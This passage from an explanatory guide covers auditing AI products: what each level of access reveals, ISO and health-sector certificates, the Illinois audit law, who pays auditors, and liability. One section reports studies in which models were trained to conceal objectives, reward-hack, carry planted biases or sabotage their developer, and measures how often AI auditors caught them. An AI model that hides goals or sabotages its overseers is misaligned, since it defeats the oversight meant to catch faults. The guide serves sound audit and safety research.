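| Queries to the finished product | Does the product have the fault? | Which stage caused it, or whether a filter is hiding others |
| Queries to earlier checkpoints too | When did the fault appear? | What the product would be like without that stage |
| Token probabilities | Did the model probably train on a large group of files? | Whether it trained on one particular file |
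| Weights | Is this the checkpoint in the record? What changed inside the model between two checkpoints? | Which examples the developer used |
| Training data, code and logs | Where did the wrong labels come from? What happens if the builder skips the stage? | Whether the record leaves anything out |
| Staff | Why did the builder choose this reward signal? Did testers raise concerns? | Anything that staff don't know or won't disclose |

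The choice of checkpoints matters as much as the depth of access. An auditor who can only query the model, but can do so at every checkpoint, will learn more about when a fault appeared than one who has only the final model's weights.

White-box access typically excludes the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor could have the bank assistant's weights and not see that credit officers used "insufficient income" as a stock phrase. Casper and colleagues also class fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box. A list of what the auditor could access is therefore more useful than a label such as "grey-box audit".

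### Can auditors find a fault that nobody has described to them?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find the objective without telling them what it was. It was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

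That result is encouraging, given that the model was trained to keep a secret. But four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped, and nobody can repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI auditor that could attempt it many times. A single attempt succeeded 13% of the time, partly because the auditor tended to stick to its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internal features as key to success. The team had used this exercise to develop the auditor, so the auditor may do worse on others.

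Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the tested model to continue. That tool didn't need the tested model's weights, and some tools that did made the auditor worse. One of these, meant to make the model more honest, often led it to confess to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. None of the tools searched training data, so these results aren't evidence against giving auditors access to it.

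The medical evidence is also mixed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 versions of a small Llama model, each with one planted bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. Their AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, and it did better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. This suggests that a product like the hospital assistant, which gives only a label, will be harder to audit.

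Auditors do better when a model's faults aren't hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes finding faults that appear only in certain contexts by fine-tuning a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them. It might have revealed the fault in the recipe-trained GPT-4o without a prompt that mentioned fish, but nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods.

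These success rates give a rough idea of how far a clean report can be trusted. Suppose that one product in ten has a hidden fault, and that an auditor finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A product with a clean report would still have about a 4.5% chance of a hidden fault. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor averaged only 22.2% on the hardest group of models. At that rate the chance would be about 8%, hardly better than the 10% without an audit. Most builders don't train their models to hide faults, so real audits may do better.

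### Certificates, assurance levels and the Illinois law

A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by showing an outside certifier that it has suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments and follows them. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, in addition to the general rules for certifying management systems (IEC, 2025). ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles problems such as data quality.

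ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on recording where data came from. But the certifier checks the company's process for keeping these records, and doesn't normally verify the record of a particular training run. A company can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A hospital should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company chose.

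US health care has its own schemes. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, worked with the Coalition for Health AI to publish guidance on responsible use of AI, and planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. URAC offers accreditation to both developers and users of health AI. These schemes deal mainly with governance, monitoring and risk management, so they could show that a hospital has someone responsible for the assistant but could not show that the nurses' labels were right.

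Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to an audit of development stages. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can provide. They consider the first level achievable now and expect the second to become achievable during 2026. The upper two still need research.

| Form of assurance | What the assessor examines | Does it cover development stages? |
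|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | Only the process for recording them |
| Health-sector schemes | Mainly governance, monitoring and risk management | Very little |
| AAL-1 | One system over a few weeks or months, including queries to several checkpoints | Slightly; the auditor takes the company's account of training largely on trust |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training data and logs, records of computing power, and interviews over several months | Partly; problems outside the samples can escape |
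| AAL-3 | All models, training data and relevant decisions over several years | Yes, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Yes, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the state's rules on catastrophic risk | Only where a training record bears on those rules |

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require annual independent audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company follows its own published safety framework.

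The Act covers only certain kinds of catastrophic incident, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't cover errors such as misfiling a patient's message about chest pain. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which might include training records, but doesn't have to trace any behaviour to a stage of development. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a supplier's Illinois audit as evidence that the supplier's model is suitable for sorting patients' messages.

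CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports one critic's complaint that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Later amendments clarified who may carry out audits, and the Act now requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of using experts in the safety of these models. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. That criticism remains fair. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes, for example, that the Act requires a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls" but doesn't define the term.

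### Who pays the auditor and who can read the report

Illinois forbids a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may worry that they will lose next year's contract if they write a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees.

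They also want research into other sources of payment, such as insurers, regulators or business customers. For medical and financial products, customers seem the most practical choice. Several hospitals that use the same assistant could jointly choose an auditor and share the cost. The hospitals would also want to know about the assistant's faults, whereas the builder might not.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to two state authorities. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The developer decides what to redact but must explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

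A hospital or bank should settle in its contract, before the audit begins, how much of the audit report it will see. Ideally it would receive every finding about the product it is buying. If the supplier won't allow that, an independent assessor could read the full report and confirm that the hidden passages don't change its conclusions. As a precedent, the evaluation organisation METR read the full version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, according to Brundage and colleagues.

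### Who is liable when several companies hold the record

If the hospital's AI assistant misses a heart attack, the supplier may have the preference data, the builder may have the nurses' labels, and the hospital may have the triage protocol in use that day. An injured patient has none of these records and may not even know the supplier exists.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers injury but not purely financial loss, so an applicant who received a misleading refusal letter would have to rely on other law. National laws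 implement the directive, so an auditor should check the relevant one.

In the United States, the answer depends largely on state law and on contracts between the companies. Injured people can't sue under the Illinois Act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

A contract can at least prevent a company from benefiting when it loses or withholds its part of the record. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. The hospital and builder could apply the same rule to disputes with each other. The builder would need a matching clause with its supplier, or it could be blamed for records the supplier withholds. The rule should also bind the hospital, because if it deleted the old triage protocol, nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the protocol was at fault.

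### Should the law require deep access?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model can easily miss rare faults and struggle to trace the ones they find. Access to data and training methods would help with both, but companies have strong incentives to withhold that access unless the law requires it. The hidden-objective exercise supports the argument for access, since searching the training data was one of the most important tools.

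Cost is a serious objection. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They warn that small companies might abandon products they can't afford to have audited. Qualified people are also scarce, and specialist organisations probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models.

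Suppliers also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights. Auditors could work at the supplier's offices, or send tests to a system that runs them without releasing the weights. Brundage and colleagues describe trials of secure hardware for this purpose, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The risk of false assurance is harder to address. If every company needs an audit, some auditors will sell quick, cheap ones. A hospital that sees "audited with full access" may then skip its own tests, even though Sheshadri and colleagues found that extra tools sometimes made their auditor less successful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a good case that every audit should at least query the system, because queries provide direct evidence about the version people will use, while a training record might describe a different one.

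The case for mandatory deep access is strongest for the builder's own stages, where an auditor can read a good part of 25,000 credit files and watch the builder repeat 17 chip-hours of training. Having every builder commission a separate audit of the same supplier would be wasteful, so one approved assessor could examine each foundation model and answer questions from all the builders that use it. If 200 builders shared a $1 million audit, each would pay $5,000. The hospital or bank would still have to test the finished product.

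### Signs of a weak audit report

- The report names the product but not the model version, system prompt and retrieved documents that the auditor tested.
- It describes the access as "full" or "extensive" without listing what the auditor opened and what the company refused to show.
- The auditor "reviewed the training data", but the company picked the sample.
- The history of training comes entirely from the company's own account, and the auditor didn't check any run against logs, hashes or bills for computing time.
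- The auditor "found no evidence" of a fault but doesn't give the number of tests or the smallest problem they could have detected.
- The company chose the test questions or saw them in advance.
- The report blames one stage on the strength of a single comparison between checkpoints.
- The auditor doesn't disclose who paid, or also advised the company on building the product.
- A certificate for the company's management process appears as proof that the model works.
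- The conclusions have no expiry date and no list of changes that would make them invalid.
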